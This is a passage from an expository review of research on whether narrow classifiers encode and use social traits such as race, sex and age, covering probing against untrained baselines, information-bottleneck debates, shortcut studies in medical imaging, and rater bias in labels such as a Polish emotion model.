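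The researchers take these numbers as evidence that the network learned more than its task, and say the figure for colour is low because colour is independent of shape. But they had made all five features statistically independent, so independence doesn't explain why colour scored lower than location and size. Colour was the easiest feature to read from the untrained networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, so an untrained Inception-v1 may also preserve colour well, and training on shape may have removed much of it. The 51% would then be what was left of colour after training, and location and size would have survived because discarding them is less useful for detecting shape.

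The same uncertainty applies to race in the gender classifier. If a probe on a random network of the same size identified race 60% of the time, gender training would have contributed almost nothing to the 62.2%. If the probe were right only 45% of the time, training would account for most of the margin over guessing. If it were right 70% of the time, gender training would have made race harder to identify.

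### Verb tense in a network that saw one tense

Experiments with text raise the further possibility that the trait came from the pretrained parts of the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which both sentences had main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

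After training, the researchers probed the networks' representations for the tense of new sentences, half of which were in the present. The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of network. When the researchers trained the same networks on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, the range was 80% to 83%. They found much the same when every sentence had a singular subject, or a singular object. To make sure the probes hadn't just memorised which words go with which tense, the researchers trained and tested the probes on different verbs.

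As with the gender classifiers trained on faces of one race, the trait was constant throughout training, and the probes found it almost as easily as when it varied. But Ravichander and colleagues had started their networks with pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, computed beforehand from a large body of other text. When they used random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy for tense dropped to between 61% and 63% in the networks that saw only the past tense. Most of the information about tense had therefore come from the pretrained vectors, not from the task.

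The remaining 11 to 13 percentage points over guessing are harder to explain. The paper calls this incidental encoding and reproduces it in an artificial task. A network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance. When the representations were smaller, the probe was less accurate, but the network did its own task equally well. This suggests that irrelevant information persists partly because the representations have room for it.

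Ravichander and colleagues compared these probes with guessing, so even here part of the probes' advantage may come from information that an untrained network would also preserve. A letter c changes the network's input, and this changes the representation too unless something cancels the effect.

### Has the classifier learned the trait or failed to discard it?

A classifier's representation is computed from the photograph, so it cannot contain more information about the person's race than the photograph does. Formally, I(Z; S) ≤ I(X; S), where X is the photograph, Z the representation, S the trait, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In one sense, then, a classifier cannot learn a trait from being trained on something else, but training can make the information easier to extract. Clues to race may be scattered over thousands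 of pixels, where only a complicated probe would find them, and training may gather them into a few directions in the representation that a simple probe can read.

A gender classifier should therefore count as having learned to recognise race only if race is easier to read from it than from the same network with random weights. Otherwise, it has only failed to discard the trait. Both outcomes are bad for privacy, but only the first would be evidence of what a classifier learns from a narrow label.

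One influential theory, based on the information bottleneck, predicts that a well-trained network will discard traits it doesn't need. The information bottleneck is the idea that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a simple yes-or-no task and tracked how much information the representation held about the label, I(Z; Y), and about the input, I(X; Z). They reported a fitting phase in which the information about the label rose, followed by a longer compression phase in which the information about the input fell. If all classifiers behaved this way, a gender classifier would gradually lose information about race during training.

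Other researchers soon disputed the finding. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Saxe and colleagues traced compression to the choice of activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each layer's weighted sums. Networks with the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends, showed compression. Networks with the now more common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, did not, yet they still did well on new data. But according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), Gabrié and colleagues later found that compression can occur with ReLU if the task contains irrelevant information.

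A more basic difficulty is that I(X; Z) may not be measurable in ordinary networks. If the input varies continuously and the network adds no randomness, I(X; Z) is generally infinite, because the exact decimals of the representation can distinguish endlessly many inputs. To get a finite number, researchers sort the values into bins or add noise, and the result depends on how they do this. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that Goldfeld and colleagues showed that estimates based on bins can track how tightly the representations cluster, not how much information the network has lost. Clustering still matters for probes, because if all pictures of women end up close together, a simple probe may miss the small differences between them, even though the representation still contains those differences.

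Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training networks in which the units of the measured layers output only 0 or 1. This makes the information finite, and they could estimate it by counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurs. But 10,000 test pictures are enough for a reliable estimate only in layers of up to about ten units. They trained 375 such networks on four data sets and often found compression late in training. In a large majority of the experiments with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the information about the input ended at least a quarter below its peak.

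In one network that classified handwritten digits, the representation ended with just over 3.3 bits of information, the amount needed to distinguish ten equally common digits. It had mostly collapsed into one pattern per digit. A gender classifier that collapsed in this way would have two patterns, and a probe could predict race from them no better than from gender alone. Other networks behaved differently, and there was no consistent link between compression and accuracy on new data. In all the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger examined closely, information about the input was highest in the first round of training, when the weights were still nearly random. This agrees with other evidence that an untrained network can preserve a lot of information about its input.

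Even when compression occurs, it doesn't necessarily remove any particular trait. Distinguishing four equally common groups takes only two bits, so a representation that shrinks from ten bits to five can still distinguish them. The theory predicts which information a network should ideally discard, but a fall in the total doesn't show that the network discarded that information. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments found partial suppression, as one would expect if training removes only some of the irrelevant information.

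Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. They compared the trained layers of nine ImageNet networks with random layers of the same shape. In most networks, reconstruction got worse with depth, but whether trained layers preserved more than random ones varied by network. To find out why, they copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. Copying the input directions that the trained weights respond to tended to improve reconstruction. Copying the relative strengths of those responses, or how often each unit is active, tended to make it worse. Training therefore seems to improve reconstruction in some ways and worsen it in others, which may be why researchers have struggled to agree on whether networks compress.

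### Trained and untrained networks side by side

To measure how much training strengthens or weakens a network's encoding of a trait, some recent studies have probed both trained and untrained networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) gives one of the clearest examples of why this comparison matters. It examined a network that designs molecules step by step and had been rewarded for making them resemble drugs. Linear probes could read properties such as size, polarity and drug-likeness from the network's representations, and probes for other features, such as whether a molecule contained a halogen, were right almost every time. These results alone do not show that the network learned much chemistry from its training.

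The researchers then ran the same probes on a network with random weights, and the probes did essentially as well on every property. For drug-likeness, which the original network had been trained to produce, the scores differed by no more than 0.005. A S and colleagues conclude that the probes succeed because of the network's structure and the way its input describes atoms. Although the network is a generator rather than a classifier, the same control would work for a classifier, and the result shows that probes can score highly even when a network has learned nothing.

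An easy test can also fail to show what training adds. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, showed pictures of dots to an untrained AlexNet and to one trained on ImageNet, whose labels name objects and not quantities. A linear probe judging which of two pictures contained more dots was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one.

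The researchers then used pictures of black and white dots, and used the probe to judge which picture had the higher proportion of white ones. In the difficult cases, the picture with the higher proportion contained fewer white dots, so choosing by number would give the wrong answer. The probe's accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than chance, and 60.6% with the trained one. In all 12 networks they tested, training had separated the directions that represent number from those that represent proportion. Training on object labels had therefore made an unrelated property easier to read from the network, which is the sense of "learning" that applies here.

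It is uncertain how far this carries over to a gender classifier. Recognising ImageNet's thousand categories requires a much richer description of pictures than a yes-or-no label does. Cho and colleagues also found the separation in networks trained without category labels or on artificial images, so it seems to come from learning to process structured pictures in general. But the result suggests a better way to test for race. A probe that identifies race in ordinary portraits may succeed by reading average brightness, which an untrained network would also preserve. A probe that had to identify race when darker skin was brightly lit and lighter skin was dimly lit might reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks that the easier test misses.

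Training can strengthen an irrelevant feature, at least for a short time. *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (Barak and Loewenstein, 2024) tested randomly initialised networks on puzzles in which one feature, such as the size of some shapes, changed regularly over five pictures. After only ten training steps on the puzzle, the network had to choose the next picture. Training made its output correlate more strongly with the relevant feature and, to a lesser extent, with irrelevant ones. Hermann and Lampinen found that irrelevant features were suppressed after 90 training passes through thousands of pictures. Perhaps irrelevant features first strengthen along with the relevant ones and weaken later, but the two studies differ too much to be sure.

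Barak and Loewenstein's networks also did almost as well when their convolutional layers stayed random. They solved 57% of the puzzles, compared with 58% when all layers were trained and 25% by chance. The random layers already extracted features that the later layers could use.

When many training labels are wrong, even the trait a classifier is trained to recognise can be easier to read from a network with random weights than from the trained one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes classifiers trained on data with some labels replaced by wrong ones. With few wrong labels, probes read the true class better from trained networks than from random ones. When 60% or 80% of the labels were wrong, probes did better on some random networks. Memorising the wrong labels had apparently damaged information that random weights would have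 preserved.

In general-purpose language models, by contrast, training clearly matters. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for single numbers in a model's representations that correspond to meaningful categories of words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and randomly initialised versions of them between 0.60 and 0.68. The random models scored above chance because similarities between inputs pass through random weights, but the researchers found no coherent categories in these models. Training a language model to predict text directly rewards organising words by meaning, whereas training a classifier to identify gender does not directly reward organising faces by race.

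None of these side-by-side comparisons concerns a social trait. Studies of social traits often report scores without a random network for comparison, and those scores can look striking. For example, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a network trained to diagnose disease from chest X-rays and a linear probe that predicted patients' demographics from the network's representations. The probe scored 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper notes that radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

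Disease was more common among older patients and varied by race in these data, so learning both traits could have helped the network predict disease. Radiologists can't see race in an X-ray, but that doesn't show that the network learned to detect it from diagnostic training. The probe was itself trained on race labels. If X-rays of different racial groups differ in ways that people overlook, a network with random weights could preserve those differences, and the probe could use them to predict race. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the 0.77 came from learning to diagnose disease.

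## If a trait is encoded, does the classifier use it?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in medical imaging, partly because many scans turned out to contain clues to a patient's race that clinicians cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has a trait than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On data sets not used in training, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

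The researchers found no ordinary explanation for the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most, and a model that combined age, sex, diagnosis and body build reached 0.65. The clues were spread across the image. In most cases one ninth of a chest X-ray was almost as informative as the whole, and the networks still predicted race well after a filter removed every anatomical feature a person could recognize.

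Results differ for other types of scan. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, 2022) could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other known differences between the patient groups. In brain MRI, Avci, Achara and colleagues (*Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, 2026) traced the demographic clues mainly to anatomy and, to a lesser extent, to image contrast that depends on the scanning procedure.

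All of these networks learned from race, sex or age labels. Their success shows that the scans contain this information, but a network trained only to detect disease may ignore it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same distinction for microscope slides of tissue. Finding demographic information in the images shows where a clinical model could use it, and researchers can then test directly whether it does.

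### What a disease classifier's representation contains

Gichoya and colleagues had also predicted race from the frozen representation of a disease classifier, and concluded that such classifiers were at risk of using it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the controls it needed. They trained two standard image networks to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, one on the CheXpert collection from Stanford and the other on the MIMIC-CXR collection from a Boston hospital. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race. For comparison, they did the same with a disease classifier trained only on White patients, a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and a network with random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from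 the other two on CheXpert.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet network, no medical images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Random weights preserve well over half of the margin over guessing when predicting race, and features learned from the everyday photographs in ImageNet account for nearly all of the rest. Training on disease labels therefore added almost nothing to the encoding of race beyond what training on everyday photographs would have added. The same held for sex, which the new layer could predict with an AUC above 0.90 from both the disease classifiers and the ImageNet network.

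A high score also can't show that the disease classifier uses race, because the new layer may rely on a direction in the representation that doesn't affect the disease layer's output. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a classifier can use a trait only if it is readable from the representation, but that being readable isn't enough to show use. They tried three other methods to get better evidence of whether the classifier uses race.

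One method was to resample the test patients. Groups in hospital data differ in age and in how often they are ill, and these differences can shift a classifier's error rates even if it ignores race. The researchers drew patients from the test set, with replacement, until the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They set the classifier's cut-off so that it wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of all patients who did have a finding. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, this error rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. After resampling, it was 21% and 20%. The gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On CheXpert, the classifier detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The makeup of the test set therefore explained most of the gap for "no finding" but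 not the gap for effusion.

The researchers next trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as the ordinary classifier's, though they might have improved if race were useful for diagnosis. The researchers point out that race was much harder to predict from the ordinary classifier than from the combined network, with an AUC about 0.17 lower. They use this to argue against the possibility that the extra training didn't help because the ordinary classifier had already learned to identify race.

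Finally, Glocker and colleagues plotted the directions along which the representations varied most. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated patients with effusion from those without any finding. It showed no visible pattern by sex or race, though younger patients clustered near "no finding". In the combined network, sex dominated the first direction and disease the second, while race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. A network can therefore encode race strongly but largely separately from disease. The effusion scores of Black and White patients still had different distributions in statistical tests. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak links.

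### Changing how strongly the trait is encoded

A more direct approach is to change how clearly the trait is encoded and see whether the errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gave a disease classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, corrections from both outputs update a shared encoder, and the researchers multiplied those from the age output by a number they chose. A positive number makes the encoder represent age more clearly, a negative number makes it represent age less clearly, and zero gives the ordinary classifier.

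The researchers trained 125 networks, five with different random seeds for each of 25 multipliers. For every network, they measured how accurately a new layer could predict age from the frozen representation. They measured unfairness by how steeply the rates of correct and false alarms changed with age. If the classifier uses age as a shortcut, networks that encode age more strongly should be less fair.

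For effusion, the ordinary classifier encoded age only weakly. The new layer's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. Patients with effusion were only three years older than the others. Even so, there was a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.22 between encoding and unfairness. (Brown and colleagues report it as negative because they measure encoding by the error in predicted age.) The correlation rose to 0.67 when they dropped patients from the training data to widen the age difference to 11 years, and disappeared when they matched the ages.

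The same experiment shows that the strength of encoding is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a classifier uses a trait. Brown and colleagues compared two sets of networks that encoded age about equally well, with age predictable from both to within about nine years. Only the networks trained on the skewed data had learned to connect age with disease. Their performance varied by 47% per decade of a patient's life, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the age-matched data.

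Brown and colleagues also tested the role of race in detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on CheXpert. The correlation between how strongly the networks encoded race and how unfair they were was 0.47, and some of the altered networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and no less accurate. This is better evidence that a disease classifier uses race than Glocker and colleagues found in the same collection, though it concerns a different condition.

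In a skin-disease classifier, by contrast, the researchers found no shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change its unfairness (correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). That correlation is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the opposite conclusions depend largely on the significance threshold. The test is meant to detect a shortcut, not to measure its size, and a small correlation in either direction is little guide to how many patients are affected.

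Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, each with a single yes-or-no task, and varied the training method and settings. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the more dangerous kind of error, which is missing a disease or wrongly declaring a patient healthy. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly had larger gaps:

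| Task | Trait | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| no finding | age | 0.82 |
| no finding | sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| cardiomegaly | age | 0.81 |
| effusion | race | 0.71 |
| pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | sex | 0.59 |

Differences between patients alone can't explain these correlations, because networks with the same task were given the same patients. But a training setting could affect encoding and fairness separately, so the correlations are weaker evidence that a classifier uses the trait than an experiment that changes the encoding would be.

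They also trained classifiers on photographs of skin and of the retina. These encoded demographic traits too, and the skin classifiers had gaps by age while the retina classifiers had gaps by sex. Training methods designed to correct shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also compared ways of choosing among the trained networks, using chest X-rays from other hospitals. Picking the network that encoded the trait least led to smaller gaps at the new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Perhaps a network that encodes less of a trait has less opportunity to rely on a link that holds at only one hospital.

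Both studies started from pretrained image networks, so neither shows what a classifier trained from random weights would learn about race or age. However, the pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a link between age and effusion, and Brown and colleagues could strengthen or remove the effect by changing only which X-rays they trained on.

### Training data skewed on purpose

Researchers who control how a trait is linked to the label can test whether a classifier uses the trait without measuring whether it is encoded. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. In the skewed training sets, most of the Alzheimer's cases were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other. The test sets had the opposite pattern. For comparison, the researchers trained baseline networks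 on data with the same proportions as the test data. A classifier that ignored sex should do about as well as the baseline, while one that had learned to associate Alzheimer's with one sex should do worse.

Performance fell markedly after training on the sex-skewed data, especially for people with Alzheimer's. It fell less after training on the race-skewed data, but that skew was also milder because the collection contained few Black participants. One of the two networks, a SwinTransformer, started from random weights, so it must have learned any link between sex and Alzheimer's from the scans and their diagnoses. This makes the experiment one of the few in medicine on a single-task classifier in the strict sense.

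The researchers tested whether the skewed networks had relied on brain regions that reveal sex or race. They used heat maps that estimate how much each region contributed to a prediction, and ranked the regions for the skewed network, the baseline, and a network trained to predict the trait. They subtracted the baseline's ranks from the other two sets and correlated the differences. A high correlation would mean that the skew had shifted the diagnosis towards regions that matter for recognising the trait.

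| Training data | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| first sex-skewed set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| second sex-skewed set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| race-skewed set | 0.32 | 0.08 (not significant) |

These correlations are inflated because both differences contain the same baseline ranks. They would correlate even if the skewed network had nothing in common with the network that predicts the trait. With three unrelated and equally variable rankings, the expected correlation is 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a further test to allow for this. For ResNet50, only the correlation of 0.85 remained significant. For the SwinTransformer, the results for the first sex-skewed set and the race-skewed set were significant, but the race-skewed result is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero.

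The drop in performance is firmer evidence than the heat maps. It shows that a diagnostic network can learn to use sex when doing so improves its predictions on the training data, much as the networks in Hall and colleagues' study learned to use inverted colours. It doesn't show how much a network would use sex in data that nobody had skewed. For race, the researchers call for a study with more Black participants.

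### Removing the trait from the representation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, asked the opposite question: how much worse do the predictions get if the trait is gone? They took frozen representations of 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and removed one patient characteristic at a time by a procedure called residualization. It has four steps:

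1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from the characteristic, such as the patient's sex.
2. Subtract the predicted values. For sex, this shifts the representations of women and men until their averages roughly coincide.
3. Train a new linear classifier for a finding, such as cardiomegaly, on what remains.
4. Compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original representations. The drop measures how much the prediction depended on the characteristic.

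They did this for 24 characteristics, ten findings and six networks. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Black or White race could be read with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the findings AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. Removing age also caused one of the larger drops, 0.012.

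The strength of a characteristic's link to the finding predicted the drop much better than how well the network encoded the characteristic. Kim and colleagues measured this link with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding among patients with the characteristic divided by the odds among the others. The odds ratio alone explained 51% of the variation in the drops, and adding the strength of encoding explained less than one percentage point more. This fits how classifiers are trained, since using a cue reduces training error only if the cue helps predict the label.

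The study's relevance to single-task classifiers is limited in two ways. First, it tested new final layers on frozen encoders, and only one of the six encoders had been trained on diagnostic labels, which came from another hospital. That encoder had the lowest measured use of race, at 0.0011. Most of the others were general-purpose models such as CLIP. Second, the procedure removes only the linear trace of a characteristic. Afterwards, a small nonlinear network could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. A linear final layer can't use this remaining information, but a classifier with more trainable layers might.

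Another problem with training a new classifier after the removal is that the drop in AUC then measures whether the classifier needs the characteristic, rather than whether the original classifier used it. If other cues can replace the characteristic, the new classifier will do just as well without it. A small drop in AUC can also hide sizeable effects on individual scores. In the cooking example with the strong utensil cue, removing gender lowers the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.90, although gender had shifted the scores of people with utensils by 13 percentage points. The drop for race in Kim and colleagues' study is 20 times smaller, so any shift in scores was probably small too, but its size can't be determined from the AUC.

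A study of pathology reports shows that a classifier can easily make up for deleted information. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that reads a report and names the part of the body where the cancer began. Its text network, trained on 3.5 million reports and five related labels, represents each report as 400 numbers. The researchers trained one model to predict the cancer site from these numbers and another to predict the patient's race. Twelve numbers were among the 50 most important for both. When they deleted all twelve and retrained the site model, its accuracy changed by 0.07%.

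Shivanna and colleagues take this as a sign that racial information barely influences the site predictions. But the twelve deleted numbers had accounted for 40% of the site model's total importance score. If deleting them made almost no difference, the other 388 must have contained nearly the same information about the cancer site, and they could have contained the same information about race too. Shivanna and colleagues acknowledge that race seems to be spread over many of the numbers, and they call the deletion a stress test of one possible route to bias.

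The twelve deleted numbers may also not be the ones that encode race. White patients made up 84% of the sample, and the race model was right for 84% of the reports, which is no better than always answering "White". The features that matter most to such a model are a poor guide to where the network encodes race. The deletion did show that the site predictions could be made without these numbers. For the three largest racial groups, the quality of those predictions changed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

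### Unequal performance without measurable use

Kim and colleagues also measured how well the predictions worked for each racial group. Averaged over nine networks, the AUC was 0.069 higher for the best-served of four groups than for the worst-served. This gap is dozens of times larger than the 0.0015 drop in overall AUC from removing race. In the six networks used for this test, removing race narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat that often accompanies it widened the gap to 0.079. They conclude that encoding, use and unequal performance are three separate quantities.

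The distinction is sound, but the comparison exaggerates it. The difference between the best and worst of four groups can never be negative, so chance variation in the smaller groups inflates that difference. Averaged over the findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

Removing race in this way could also hardly have narrowed the gap. The procedure subtracts the same list of numbers from the representation of everyone in a racial group. In a linear classifier, this shifts all of the group's scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. AUC depends only on that order, so the group's AUC can change only through the retraining. Such a shift could still matter a great deal in a clinic, because if a classifier adds a little to every Black patient's score, more of them will pass a fixed cut-off, whether they are ill or not.

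This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree. Brown and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a cut-off, which such a shift changes directly. Kim and colleagues tested whether removing a trait would narrow the gaps in AUC, which the shift has little effect on. They found larger gaps in error rates than in AUC, with false alarm rates differing by 0.14 to 0.17 across age and racial groups. Testing whether removing race narrows those gaps would be more informative.

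The answer also depends on the trait. The studies largely agree about age. Kim and colleagues found that age was among the characteristics their classifiers used most, it had two of the three strongest correlations in Yang and colleagues' table, and even Glocker and colleagues could see it in their plots. The studies disagree more about race and sex, for which the odds ratios in MIMIC-CXR were mostly small. Brown and colleagues found a race shortcut for cardiomegaly, while Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence of one for effusion. Both results may be right, since how much using race helps a classifier can differ between diseases and hospitals.

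A classifier may also use a trait more when developers retrain part of the network than when they only fit a new layer to a frozen one. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested this with RETFound, a general-purpose model for retinal photographs. A linear classifier on the frozen model detected glaucoma in PAPILA, a small collection in which the patients were older than the healthy people. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age was 0.26. After Sharma retrained the last few layers of the model on the same task, the correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.50, although the AUC for glaucoma barely changed. On a larger collection with a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. An audit of a frozen encoder can therefore miss a shortcut that appears or grows when a developer trains the network for its task.

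### When the trait is medically relevant

Showing that a classifier uses a trait doesn't establish whether it should. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If removing age makes a glaucoma classifier less accurate, the classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Or removing age may have also removed some signs of glaucoma, because they resemble signs of ageing.

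Sharma separates these explanations by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. If removing them still lowers accuracy more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes, the disease and the trait must share some visual signs. On PAPILA, removing age and sex had lowered AUC by between 0.03 and 0.09. After pairing by age, which left only 79 pairs, Sharma could detect no drop. Sharma also detected no drop for a second eye dataset and for two findings in chest X-rays, though in some cases only after pairing by sex as well as age.

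Sharma concludes that all of these classifiers used age or sex because it predicted the disease in their training data. How well a model encoded age was again a poor guide to how much the model used it. DINOv2, a model trained on everyday photographs, encoded age less well than RETFound on PAPILA but lost more accuracy when Sharma removed age and sex.

The test is not very sensitive, however, and could easily miss a modest overlap between glaucoma and ageing. In one check, Sharma shifted the classifier's representations of diseased eyes to resemble those of older eyes. Removing age and sex then lowered AUC by 0.125 among all patients but by only 0.007 among the pairs, because the retrained classifier recovered most of the lost signal from other features.

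A trait can also be readable simply because the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a representation contained only the true diagnosis, and 30% of one group and 10% of another had the disease. A probe could tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.60, although the network had learned nothing about them. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use this kind of argument to show that readability doesn't by itself explain unfairness. They also show that if a representation contained no trace of the group, a classifier using it would have to flag equal shares of both groups as ill. In the example above, the two groups' error rates would then add up to at least 20 percentage points.

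Differences in disease rates explain only a small part of what real networks encode. Parikh and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers from which a probe could identify sex with an AUC of 0.98. They reduced this to about 0.6 while lowering the AUC for the disease by only 0.01, so most of the encoding was unnecessary for the diagnosis. In tests with *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, sex and race were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

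Researchers also disagree about which uses of a trait to call shortcuts. For Sharma, a classifier takes a shortcut whenever it relies on age because age predicts the disease in the data. Brown and colleagues use the word only if the trait's influence makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its accuracy, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable. A glaucoma classifier that gives older people higher scores is therefore taking a shortcut by Sharma's definition, even if their risk really is higher, but by Brown and colleagues' definition it may be making reasonable use of a risk factor.

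A classifier that uses a real risk factor can still be wrong about unusual patients. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a classifier that takes sex into account may be more accurate overall but still miss the disease in men. In Sharma's study, the ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were, on average, 15 years older than those with the lowest scores. Yet the two groups had similar estimated cup-to-disc ratios, a measurement doctors use to look for glaucoma. The classifier apparently gave the older group's healthy eyes higher scores because older people in general are more likely to have glaucoma.

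## Can the labels themselves carry social attitudes into a narrow model?

Many classifiers learn from labels that record someone's judgement, such as whether a comment is toxic or a text is positive. A diagnosis of glaucoma, by contrast, is meant to record a fact about the eye, though it can be wrong. Training on judgements teaches the model to predict what the people who supplied the labels would say. If those people judge some groups more harshly than others, a model that does the same counts as correct, because training checks its predictions only against their labels.

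### Attitudes that count as correct answers

Suppose that raters score how positive a text is on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each score r is the sum of three parts:

r = t(x) + a(g) + e

Here t(x) is the score that text x would get from someone with no feelings about the people it mentions, a(g) is the raters' shared attitude to the group g that the text mentions, and e is each rater's individual error, which averages to zero. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average score for each text, t(x) + a(g). If the raters take 6 points off every text about a governing-party politician, the best possible model also takes off 6 points.

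More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging five raters reduces it to about 9 points and averaging 500 reduces it to about 1, but the 6-point deduction remains. More texts only help the model estimate that deduction more precisely.

A model that could recognise cooking perfectly would gain nothing from using gender as a shortcut. But when the raters' attitude to a social group is part of the label, knowing the group helps to predict the label however well the model understands the text. A shortcut also causes mistakes on exceptions, such as men at stoves, and a good test set can reveal these mistakes. If the same raters label the test set, however, copying their attitude raises the model's measured accuracy. The same problem affects reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer.

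### The Polish emotion model

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited a model that their own laboratory had built to score emotion in Polish political texts. Twenty annotators, all psychology students familiar with Polish politics, had rated 10,000 short social media texts for valence (how negative or positive a text is), arousal and six emotions. Five annotators rated each text. The researchers had then fine-tuned a pretrained Polish language model on the ratings. The model predicts all eight scores, so it is slightly broader than a single-task classifier, but the audit covered only valence. On new texts, its valence scores correlated at 0.87 with the annotators' ratings.

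The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone, then in neutral sentences about things like buying groceries and in political sentences about things like supporting free trade. A name alone has no tone, yet the scores for names ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100. Politicians from the right-wing ruling coalition, Zjednoczona Prawica, tended to score lowest. Those from the centrist opposition group Koalicja Obywatelska scored 5.8 points higher, after allowing for gender.

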